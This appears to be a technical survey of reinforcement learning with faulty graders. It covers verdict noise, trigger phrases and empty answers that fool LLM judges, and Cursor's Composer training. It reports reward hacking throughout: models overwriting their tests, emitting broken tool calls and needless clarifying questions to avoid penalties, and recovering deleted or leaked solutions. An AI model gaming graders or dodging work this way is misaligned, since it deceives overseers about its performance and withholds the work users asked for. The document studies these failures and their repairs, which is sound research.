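Flipping verdicts individually can create differences in reward within a group that had none. Suppose all 16 attempts at a problem are right. Flipping the whole group makes all 16 rewards zero, and the policy stays the same. If each verdict instead flips separately with a probability of 10%, the chance that none flips is 0.9^16, or 18.5%. The other 81% of such groups produce an update that penalises correct programs. When just one verdict flips, that program gets an advantage of −3.9, larger in size than any other in the group.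 Groups in which every attempt is right become more common as the model improves, so individual flips may do the most harm late in training. Plesner and colleagues point out more generally that rescaling each group separately can produce different learning signals from the same average rewards, but they don't claim that this fully explains the results.

Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected single flips to slow learning but have little effect on the final score. The Python experiments contradict that expectation, at least within the training budget those experiments used.

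At a flip rate of 50%, J is zero, and Lv's training collapsed. But the Python model peaked at 59.9%, up from 48.7% before training. The penalty for responses without a code block was never flipped, so the model kept learning to present its program properly even though the test results carried no information.

### How often real graders are wrong

Researchers set the error rates in these experiments. Real error rates vary widely with the grader and what it checks. Gupta and Joshi collected measurements from many audits, and the J values below are calculated from these measured rates.

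| Grader for maths answers | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model, on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

*The reward model's wrong answers were artificially corrupted ones*

Rule-based checkers mostly make false negatives. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right, usually with differences in language, format or notation. Settings matter as much as the choice of software. Four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of reference answers rewritten in a different form. On general science questions, where answers are less standardised, rule-based checkers recognised only 35% to 58% of the right answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers make false negatives more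 often as the trained models get stronger.

Software tests more often err by accepting wrong programs (false positives), because a short test suite leaves many cases unchecked. When researchers used 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, measured success rates fell by up to 19–29%. The original tests for MBPP, the Python problems that Plesner and colleagues used, accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that a longer suite rejected, but on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong. The 90.0% score "without errors" therefore came from a grader that made some errors.

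One audit of SWE-bench Verified, the checked set of real software bugs, used an automated attacker to look for incorrect repairs that pass the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. The share of wrong repairs that pass in ordinary training may be much lower.

Having a language model write more tests doesn't reliably solve the problem. In the same audit, tests that a language model wrote to close the loopholes wrongly rejected the reference repair 61.9% of the time. If a defective test rejects every correct repair of a bug, the false-negative rate for that bug is 100% and J is −a, which can't be positive. The new tests may block a bad repair but also leave the agent with nothing useful to learn from that task.

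Language models can also grade directly. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B separately with two such graders, which predicted whether each test would pass. The peak score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. Both graders accepted over 90% of the correct results, but a larger share of what the smaller grader accepted was wrong. Each grader had only one run and judged the output of a different policy, so we can't tell from this comparison which kind of error caused the difference.

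### What the formula assumes

The derivation treats each question separately and uses averages over many attempts. A single J for a whole dataset can hide questions where J is negative. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 10% of the questions and the grader is otherwise perfect. J is 1 on the other 90%. Where the key is wrong, the grader rejects every right answer and accepts one wrong answer, so the model learns that answer. More training makes this worse, because the error repeats every time the question comes up instead of averaging out.

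A study in the survey by Gupta and Joshi built answer keys of this kind from the trained model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five maths tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The correction for known error rates failed here even with the true rates. The study's title calls noisy data "destructive", which doesn't necessarily contradict the results with random flips, because the two kinds of error are different.

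The formula also assumes that the grader's error rates stay constant, but the answers it grades change as the policy trains. In one measurement outside reinforcement learning, a language model grading without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. For the stronger model, J would be negative if the grader also rejected more than 17% of the correct answers.

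None of these experiments trained an agent that acts over many steps, and Gupta and Joshi found no training study of grader errors for such agents. The algebra still applies to a single reward at the end of a trajectory, since it uses only whether the attempt succeeded and whether the grader accepted it. A milestone reward has several checks, each with its own error rates, and the formula for J doesn't cover how those errors combine.

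The most important assumption is that the chance of the grader accepting an answer depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose a grader's only mistake is to accept any wrong answer that contains a certain phrase. If 1% of the policy's wrong answers contain the phrase, J is 0.99 and the grader looks almost perfect. But those answers earn a reward and the other wrong answers don't, so training makes the phrase more common. Once every answer contains it, the false-positive rate is 100% and J is 0.

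## Graders whose mistakes an agent can learn to trigger

A phrase that makes the grader accept wrong answers can spread even if it is rare at first. Suppose a policy never solves a certain question, and 1% of its wrong answers contain the phrase. About 7.7% of groups of eight then contain it, usually in just one attempt, and GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65. No update makes the phrase less likely, because a group without it gets no reward and produces no update. As the phrase becomes more common, more groups contain it and it spreads faster. A grader that accepts half of all wrong answers at random makes 50 times as many mistakes at the start, but the wrong answers it accepts vary each time, so the effects tend to cancel.

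Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

### Sums with a planted trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such mistakes in a grader for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums exactly, so the team could measure true accuracy while rewarding something else. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. For each update, the model made four attempts at each of 64 new sums. For each model, only the grader changed between runs.

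| Grader's mistake | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |

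*Accuracy on 500 new sums, checked exactly*

The "python" grader made very few mistakes at the start of training, yet it did by far the most damage. Even with 16 attempts at each sum, the collapsed Qwen model solved only 4% of the sums, down from 86% before training.

Rewarding a word also changed how the models answered, and the change depended on the word. An answer that opened with "Certainly" usually worked through the sum, so accuracy rose at first. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly every attempt earned a reward of 1 and the updates stopped. Some of the rise to 64.3% may not reflect better arithmetic, since the untrained Qwen model already scored 53.3% when the team made its sampling less random.

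Accepting near misses caused a plateau in the same way. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the grader made fewer mistakes at the start but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided error taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

Systematic false negatives did much less harm, because a policy can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write repetitive text that the language detector misclassified. Both then improved at the sums, though later than usual.

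### Plateau or collapse

To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They calculate each attempt's advantage using the exact grader, then average it over the attempts that contain the trigger. A positive value means answers with the trigger are right more often than average.

In an invented set of 100 attempts, 20 are right. The standard deviation is 0.4, so a right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = +2 and a wrong one has −0.5. A phrase's conditional advantage is the average advantage of the attempts that contain it. One phrase appears in ten attempts, five of them right, so its conditional advantage is (5 × 2 − 5 × 0.5) / 10 = +0.75. Another phrase also appears in ten attempts, all of them wrong, so its conditional advantage is −0.5. If a grader rewards one of these phrases until every answer contains it, and answers with that phrase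 stay as accurate as before, accuracy settles at 50% for the first phrase and falls to zero for the second.

Gupta and Joshi summarise the predictor as conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. This gives 0.1 × 0.75 = +0.075 for the first phrase and 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.05 for the second. Up to a constant, the product measures how accuracy initially changes as a phrase becomes slightly more likely. But Egashira and colleagues treat the two factors separately, and four of the 51 three-word phrases they tested on OLMo show why.

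| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Product | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | +0.011 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | +0.033 | 68% |

Final accuracy doesn't rise or fall steadily with the product. The first phrase led the model to repeat its instructions instead of answering. The second had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and it died out. Right answers also earn a reward of 1, so they compete with the trigger. Training reinforces whichever the policy produces more often. A rare phrase that tends to accompany right answers can become more common along with them, as "add the first" did. Single words followed this pattern less consistently than three-word phrases.

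The effect also depends on how reliably the trigger earns a reward. When "python" earned the undeserved reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger and learned almost normally. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but the exact grader determines that advantage, so it doesn't depend on how often the faulty grader rewards the trigger.

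Training reinforces wrong answers containing a trigger when they score above the mean reward on average. Suppose the grader gives 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest, and accepts a wrong answer containing the trigger with probability f. If the mean reward is m, such answers score f − m above the mean on average. With m at 0.2 and f at 0.5, that is +0.3, compared with +0.8 for a right answer. Once the mean passes 0.5, training on average penalises these wrong answers. If the trigger always works, they never score below the mean, because the mean cannot exceed 1.

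### Stock phrases and empty answers

When one of their training runs collapsed, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) discovered a flaw in their grader that nobody had planted. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference answer and decided yes or no. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and many were just stock phrases for introducing reasoning, with no reasoning after them. The grader kept approving them. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of outputs became the same phrase.

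Zhao and colleagues then tested many graders on ten responses with no content. On average, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 67% of the time, the 7B version 13%, and OpenAI's o1 6%, so a larger grader was not always safer. Having the grader reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72B model's rate to 51% but raised the 7B model's to 40%.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 500 maths problems with GRPO, using Qwen3-30B as the grader, and repeated the training with different random seeds. They define collapse as the grader wrongly approving at least 200 of the 8,000 outputs in a run, a much milder criterion than accuracy near zero. By this definition, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, as did 3 of 10 on a second set of problems. Across both sets, 88% of the wrongly approved outputs were empty.

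A grader that writes out its reasoning can fail in a different way: when an answer is missing or cut off, it may supply one in its reasoning and then approve it. This happened when Li and colleagues used a grader called general-verifier, and all five training runs collapsed.

Improving a grader's accuracy can make it easier to exploit. *From Accuracy to Robustness* describes a 1.5-billion-parameter grader that became more accurate on a fixed set of answers after extra training. During reinforcement learning, its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts until about update 450, then rose sharply while the quality of the answers fell. The policy had learned to earn rewards by writing single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. The same grader without the extra training stayed reliable in that experiment.

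Fixed rules can also have exploitable flaws. Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles in which a model had to find a rule that sorts examples into classes. The checker tested only the labels, and trained models learned to list them without finding the rule. But some systematic mistakes stay harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines the incomplete tests that come with MBPP, the set of Python problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, these tests inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on new problems, and the undeserved rewards did not grow over 800 updates.

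### Grading the reasoning step by step

A process reward model scores the steps of a solution. It can reward progress before the policy reaches a right answer, but it can also reward steps that only look like good reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report that Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy against a process reward model that had withstood direct attempts to fool it. Rephrasing the trained policy's responses removed 43% of the gain in reward, which suggests that much of the gain had come from wording.

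In another study in the survey, Agrawal, Liu and Huang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a process reward model as the whole reward. The trained model's accuracy on school maths fell from 71% to 31%. They avoided the problem by using the step scores only when every attempt in a group failed, since an outcome reward then gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Otherwise, final answers determined the reward. This method doesn't protect against mistakes in checking the final answer.

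### Whether the policy finds the trigger

In the experiments by Li and colleagues, two runs that differed only in their random seed had 25 and 5,629 wrongly approved outputs on the second set of problems. But Egashira and colleagues got the same kinds of plateau and collapse with all three seeds they tried. Chance probably matters most when the policy rarely produces the trigger at first.

The arithmetic task showed a similar problem with two other GRPO-like algorithms and with a larger model, OLMo3-32B. This is strong evidence that the faulty rewards caused the damage, although the three algorithms are closely related.

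Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a different starting model that had already learned to follow instructions, avoided one collapse. It never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as well as it would have with an exact grader. But it did worse than the other models when the grader accepted near misses. It could already produce nearly right answers, and its accuracy declined at all but the smallest margin.

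A weaker model can also be safer because it never produces output that triggers the grader's flaws. Li and colleagues had found text that fooled another grader, Omni-Judge, on more than 96% of maths questions. Their 0.5-billion-parameter policy never produced such text, and training did not collapse. *From Accuracy to Robustness* gives the same explanation for why its untrained grader was not exploited despite known weaknesses, but does not test that explanation with a stronger policy. A more capable model can also have less to gain from exploiting a grader. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against Qwen3-30B, it solved more problems and none of its three runs met their definition of collapse.

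Training before reinforcement learning can introduce the behaviour. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which models could overwrite the tests that graded them. Six models first imitated example solutions, 1.2% of which contained this kind of reward hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 updates of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the imitation stage, two of eight models learned to hack, but their performance only levelled off. The numbers are too small to show that the examples made hacking more common, though the examples may have made it more damaging. Removing the bad examples prevented the hacking that models learned from them.

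### Repairing the grader

| Repair | Mistakes in the test | Result during training |
|---|---|---|
| Use a grader trained to classify answers | Any that a 7B policy could find | No exploitation in one run |
| Retrain the grader before the run | Any that a 0.5B policy could find, mainly approval of empty answers | No collapse in 20 runs, compared with 8 in 20 |
| Use an exact grader for one update in ten | Planted mistakes that caused plateaus | Mostly a delay instead of a plateau |
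| Use an exact grader for every second update | The planted "python" trigger | No collapse |

**Classifying instead of generating text.** In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the average reward from a grader trained to classify answers stayed within 0.004 of the average from GPT-4o's verdicts. A grader that writes no reasoning gives the policy less text to influence, but policies still exploited Qwen3-30B in experiments by Li and colleagues, where it answered only yes or no. Training the grader to separate right answers from wrong ones may therefore matter more than the form of its verdict. The classifier also differed from the other graders in its underlying model and training data, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

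**Retraining the grader.** Li and colleagues searched for text that fooled their grader and retrained it to reject that text before the run began. On the first set of maths problems, the average number of wrongly approved outputs fell from 655 to 42. Retraining also eliminated nearly all approvals of empty answers. But another search produced 3,954 new strings, and on about 10% of questions at least one of them fooled the retrained grader. Two of the 10 runs with the retrained grader also ended with very short answers, so undeserved rewards were probably not the only reason the answers shrank.

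Zhao and colleagues retrained graders on 20,000 opening sentences from solutions, all labelled as wrong. Their 7-billion-parameter grader then accepted the ten empty responses only 0.1% of the time on average. They also found that leaving the question out of the grader's prompt, so that it saw only the response and the reference answer, cut the 72B model's acceptance of these responses on school maths from 88% to zero. Acceptance fell from 51% to 5% on one set of more general questions, but only from 62% to 50% on another. They did not train a policy with either the retrained grader or the shortened prompt.

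Retraining the grader during the run could help it stay accurate as the policy changes, but there is little evidence for this. Gupta and Joshi count seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, and none of the defences they describe from these studies involves retraining the grader during the run. They do report that a process reward model became less accurate as the policy changed, which is a reason to try retraining.

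**Adding an exact grader.** Egashira and colleagues alternated between a faulty grader and an exact one. In most cases the trigger still spread to every answer. The faulty grader then approved everything and so produced no updates, which left the policy learning only from the exact grader. This works for plateaus because the policy can still solve some problems when the faulty updates stop. The "python" trigger destroyed that ability before then unless the exact grader handled every second update.

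**Auditing the current policy's outputs.** In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, GPT-4o checked the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, which revealed the divergence near update 450. The check detected when the policy exploited the grader with symbols and gibberish but didn't stop it. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of 16 programs per problem before training predicted where the incomplete Python tests would reward wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of those expected rewards. But an audit before training can't find flaws that the policy reaches only later.

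The auditor can have exploitable flaws too. In one study in the survey, policies trained against graders that reasoned before judging produced outputs that also fooled the stronger model used as the auditor. In another study, an auditing agent independent of the grader flagged all six runs in which the policy had exploited planted biases.

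## A coding assistant trained on its users' reactions

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, trains the agent's model, Composer, partly on how customers respond to its work. The company has described two cases in which the model learned to avoid work it might get wrong. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the editor became Grok Build that November (Bonifacic, 2026).

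### Knowing when to suggest nothing

Cursor first tried live training on Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept with probability p, a suggestion has an expected reward of

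0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the expected reward only if p is above 25%. The designers chose that threshold, and the reward trains the model to show suggestions only above it.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions per request as before. The higher acceptance rate came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

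### A new Composer every five hours

Composer edits files and runs commands over many steps, so its users react to much more than a single suggestion. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains it on live use. The company collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then runs the new version on a set of tests, including tasks from its own engineers' work, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so the model being updated is nearly the same as the one the users responded to.

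Cursor keeps the exact reward secret. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, its research lead for Composer 2, says only that the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about the model's output. ZenML's *Reinforcement learning for code generation and agent based development tools* summarises a team discussion of possible signs: whether users accept an edit, whether the code stays, whether they switch to another model, and whether they stop using the product. The team was wary of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons because the users who press them may not be typical.

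Cursor tested live training on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. Edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, numbers of users or margins of error. If the 2.28% is a rise in the share of edits that stayed, a model could also achieve it by attempting only safe edits, just as Tab raised its acceptance rate by suggesting less. Reporting how often each version made edits would help show whether this happened.

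Live training also has a limited role. Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks supplied computing infrastructure for Composer, calls it "the cherry on top". Composer first has to become good through simulated tasks, because users would abandon a poor model and stop supplying feedback. Simulation also lets the trainer compare several attempts at the same task, as GRPO does, while a real request gets only one attempt.

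### Attempts that never counted

Composer sometimes writes a tool call that the software cannot execute. Cursor originally discarded examples with these invalid calls from the training data, so they never brought a negative reward. As a result, the model learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

To illustrate the incentive, suppose an attempt earns +1 if it satisfies the user and −1 if it does not, with a baseline of zero.

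| Chance of satisfying the user | Ordinary attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

*Expected rewards in the invented example*

A discarded attempt has no effect on the update, which amounts to a reward of 0. That is higher than the average reward for an ordinary attempt when the chance of success is below 50%. Training doesn't reinforce discarded attempts directly. But on hard tasks, it keeps making ordinary attempts less likely, and because the probabilities add up to 1, the alternatives, including discarded attempts, become more likely.

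Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. In the last column, trying is better whenever there is any chance of success. But if the penalty for a broken call were only 0.5, the model would still score higher on average by breaking the call on tasks with a success rate below 25%.

Jackson and colleagues present this as reward hacking, but discarding attempts is a form of filtering, which is as much a part of the algorithm as of the reward. Whether the model learns to make broken calls also depends on the baseline. If the trainer ran several attempts at each task and compared only the ones it kept, their advantages would add up to zero, and on average nothing would push the model towards broken calls. With one attempt per request, the baseline has to come from elsewhere. If it is an average over many requests, ordinary attempts at hard tasks fall below it, and the model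 again has an incentive to make broken calls. A critic that accurately predicted the difficulty of each request would remove most of that incentive.

Leaving out other kinds of attempt can cause similar trouble. Some developers exclude attempts that exceed the length limit from training, and one group found that output length then grew too quickly. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor research team, 2026) mentions this result and explains that the team kept such attempts when training Composer 2 because small tests had shown no benefit from dropping them.

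Even when the reward counts every broken call, one call to a nonexistent tool among hundreds of valid calls barely changes the reward for the whole attempt if the agent recovers. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor added a kind of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model with a hint. In this case the hint is a list of the available tools, which the trainer inserts just before the mistake to make the teacher less likely to repeat it. The trainer applies the distillation only at that point, adding information that the reward lacks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* does not report how much this method alone improved the model.

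### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. Bad code could lower the reward, so the model learned to avoid penalties by asking the user a clarifying question and putting off risky edits. Its editing rate began to fall. The slide agent avoided penalties in a similar way by reviewing an empty deck, but a clarifying question is often the right response. A programmer who asks for a faster page without saying which one may not want the agent to guess.

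Jackson and colleagues write that "the incentive never reverses" because of a quirk in the reward. They don't explain the quirk, but the incentive also never reverses under a reward that only penalises. The table compares the simplified reward for Tab with an invented penalty-only reward, in which a bad edit earns −1 and a good edit or a question earns 0.

| Chance that the change is good | Tab: show it | Penalty only: make the edit | Hold back |
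|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | +0.70 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 60% | +0.35 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.05 | −0.80 | 0 |

*Expected rewards for acting and for holding back*

Tab's reward favors holding back only when the chance of success is below 25%, while the penalty-only reward favors it whenever success is uncertain. Under the penalty-only reward, a model that is right 95% of the time gains less from asking than one that is right 60% of the time, but both still score higher by asking.

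If each question carried a small penalty, say 0.2 in this example, the model would do better to edit whenever its chance of a good edit was above 80%. It would still ask about ambiguous requests, where its chance of making the right edit is low. Roitman recommends rewarding apt questions and penalising excessive ones, which gives finer control but needs a grader that can tell them apart.

Cursor noticed the falling editing rate through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise it. One of the company's evaluations checks whether the model leaves code alone when a user has only asked about it. A model that never edits anything would pass, so that test alone would have missed the problem. Another evaluation covers ambiguous requests.

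### Answers left behind in simulated projects

Composer 2.5 found other workarounds during simulated training, where tests take the place of users. For some tasks, Cursor had an agent delete the code for one feature from a working project and leave the rest running. Composer then had to rebuild the feature, and the project's tests determined the reward.

Some projects still contained traces of the missing code. In one, Composer recovered details of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. In another, it reconstructed the interface of an outside library from compiled code. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring agents. It attributes them to the model's growing skill and the large number of generated tasks, 25 times as many as for Composer 2.

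The tests may have correctly shown that the rebuilt features worked, but the model practised recovering code when it was supposed to practise writing it. Deleting the leftover files would fix such a task without changing the reward, the model or the algorithm.

Other developers have had similar trouble. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) calls leaked solutions a recurring failure in training on software repairs and describes a dedicated agent that searches the training environments for leaks. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a coding agent found reference solutions in a project's version history or downloaded them, so the developers hid the history and disabled the commands that read it.

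The finished Composer 2.5 also used existing answers when they were available. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes Cursor's test of the model on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software bugs with known fixes. The model's score fell from 74.7% to 54.0% when Cursor blocked access to each project's history and most of the internet. Some of the drop may have come from losing legitimate reference material, and the test can't show whether training on deleted features encouraged the model to look for existing answers.

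### Whether users are harder to fool

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of reward hacking but also makes hacks easier to detect. The model can learn to exploit any stage that turns a user's behaviour into a reward. In a simulated test, a successful hack just produces a higher score, but users who are trying to get work done notice when the model hasn't done it. The company treats each hack as a bug report.

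Cassano gives another reason to prefer real use. He says models can sometimes detect that they are in a simulated environment and then try tricks that they don't use in production. Training on real sessions removes that difference.

The two live failures only partly support Cursor's argument, because the model did not need to fool a user in either case. Users may well have been annoyed when a task ended in a broken call, but the software discarded those examples. When the model asked a needless question, the user had no code to judge. Users' good judgement helps only when it affects the reward, and the problem with clarifying questions was found by monitoring the editing rate. Jackson and colleagues are right that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it produces a better model by definition, but in both failures the reward did not capture what users wanted.

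Users' reactions can also be a poor measure even when the software records them correctly. GitHub originally optimised its Copilot assistant for the share of suggestions that users accepted. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so the company added other measures, including how much accepted text users kept. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a security flaw that surfaces months later would not count against the edit that introduced it.

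Cursor's account is good evidence that these failures happened, since a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product, but it is weaker evidence about what limited the agent. The editing rate stabilised after Cursor changed the reward, but the company did not report a parallel run with the old reward or try a different model or algorithm under the faulty one. In the invented examples, a stronger model would break fewer calls because fewer tasks would fall below the 50% threshold. Under the penalty-only reward, though, it would still do better by asking than by editing, however strong it became.

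Cursor expects agents to work for hours between messages from the user. Feedback will then be rarer, but it will cover a finished piece of work, so the agent will have less to gain by postponing a single edit. Credit assignment will also become harder.

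## Random rewards that raised test scores

A reward decided by a coin toss has a J of zero, so it cannot teach a model which answers are right. Yet when Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on such a reward, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, nearly three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards. Judging by this result, the reward hardly looks like the bottleneck.

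### Five rewards for one model

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a language model specialised in mathematics. The team trained it under five different rewards using GRPO, with 16 attempts per question and no KL penalty. Before this training, it solved 49.4% of the test problems.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
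| The untrained model's most common answer, only on questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

*Change in accuracy on MATH-500 after 300 updates*

Rewarding wrong answers could plausibly help, because a wrong answer often follows mostly sound reasoning. That explanation doesn't apply to random rewards, which are unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. The probability of a reward hardly mattered. Accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points even when only one attempt in a thousand earned a reward, and it stayed the same only when none did.

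The effect depended heavily on the model and also on the test. Llama and OLMo models gained little from the random reward or got worse. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 10.2 points, while correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's release, the rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

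### Gains available without training

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while solving a problem, although it cannot run the code and has to make up the output. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy had stayed the same for answers with code and for answers without it, this shift would have added about 10 percentage points to the model's score, roughly half the gain. The estimate assumes that the questions where the model switched to code were no harder than the others.

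A prompt can produce the same shift. When Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the untrained model scored 64.4%. The same sentence cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Llama wrote no code without the prompt, so training had no useful coding habit to strengthen.

Adding a paragraph of Latin placeholder text to the prompt raised untrained Qwen's score from 49.4% to 68.8%, only two points below its score after random-reward training. Most nonsense prompts may not work this well, but the result shows that 49.4% greatly understates what the model could already do. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the standard chat template, which marks where the user's question and the model's answer begin, also made the untrained model much less accurate. They attribute much of the apparent gain from training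 to the model getting used to this template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat the starting model with a good prompt, which requires no extra training.

### The cap on each update

None of this explains why random rewards would strengthen a useful habit when their effects should cancel out on average.

Shao and colleagues suggest that the direction comes from GRPO's cap on each update. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20% since the model wrote the attempts, rewards stop pushing it up, but penalties still push it down. After a fall of more than 20%, penalties stop pushing it down, but rewards still push it up. For a token with a probability of 0.02, the limits are therefore 0.016 and 0.024. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the lower limit is 0.68, but the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can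 reach. The cap therefore creates a net push back up after a large fall in this token's probability but no net push back down after a rise, so the policy drifts towards what it already tends to write.

When the team removed the cap, random rewards no longer raised accuracy on average, but individual runs varied widely and some reached high scores. The team also adjusted the batch sizes so that the cap never took effect. Those runs showed no gain either, but they made only an eighth as many updates.

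Chen, Li and colleagues (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2025) repeated the experiment with similar settings and a different prompt, and found almost the reverse. Accuracy often improved without the cap and sometimes fell with it. The cap affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they estimated that its contribution to the update was at least 17 times smaller than the rest. That ratio is weaker evidence against the cap's importance than it appears, because the rest of the update averages out to zero under random rewards, while the cap's small contribution can add up if it keeps pushing in the same direction.

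Random rewards can raise scores without the cap, though the cap may help to strengthen existing habits. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the solutions of a stronger reasoning model, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 updates without the cap, before its training became unstable. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* still presents the cap as the explanation for such gains.

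### Questions the model had already seen

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's original training data included the test questions, so they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the questions and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen could complete 20% of the questions in AIME 2024 and none in AIME 2025. Its gains from random rewards were also largest on MATH-500 and smallest on AIME 2025.

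To remove the leak, the team generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen on those. Correct rewards steadily improved performance. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems that faded on the 10-step ones, and rewarding inaccurate answers made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that the original result is explained by leaked questions, not by Qwen's strength in mathematics.

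However, the experiment changed the type of problem as well as whether the problems had leaked. Long chains of arithmetic with decimal answers may give a model few useful behaviors to strengthen, whether or not the problems were in its training data.

Memorisation alone does not explain why the model scored only 49.4% before training. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that faulty rewards make the model better at retrieving answers it had stored but often failed to produce. As they trained Qwen on wrong answers, it assigned increasingly higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers, but lower probability to the text as a whole. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell.

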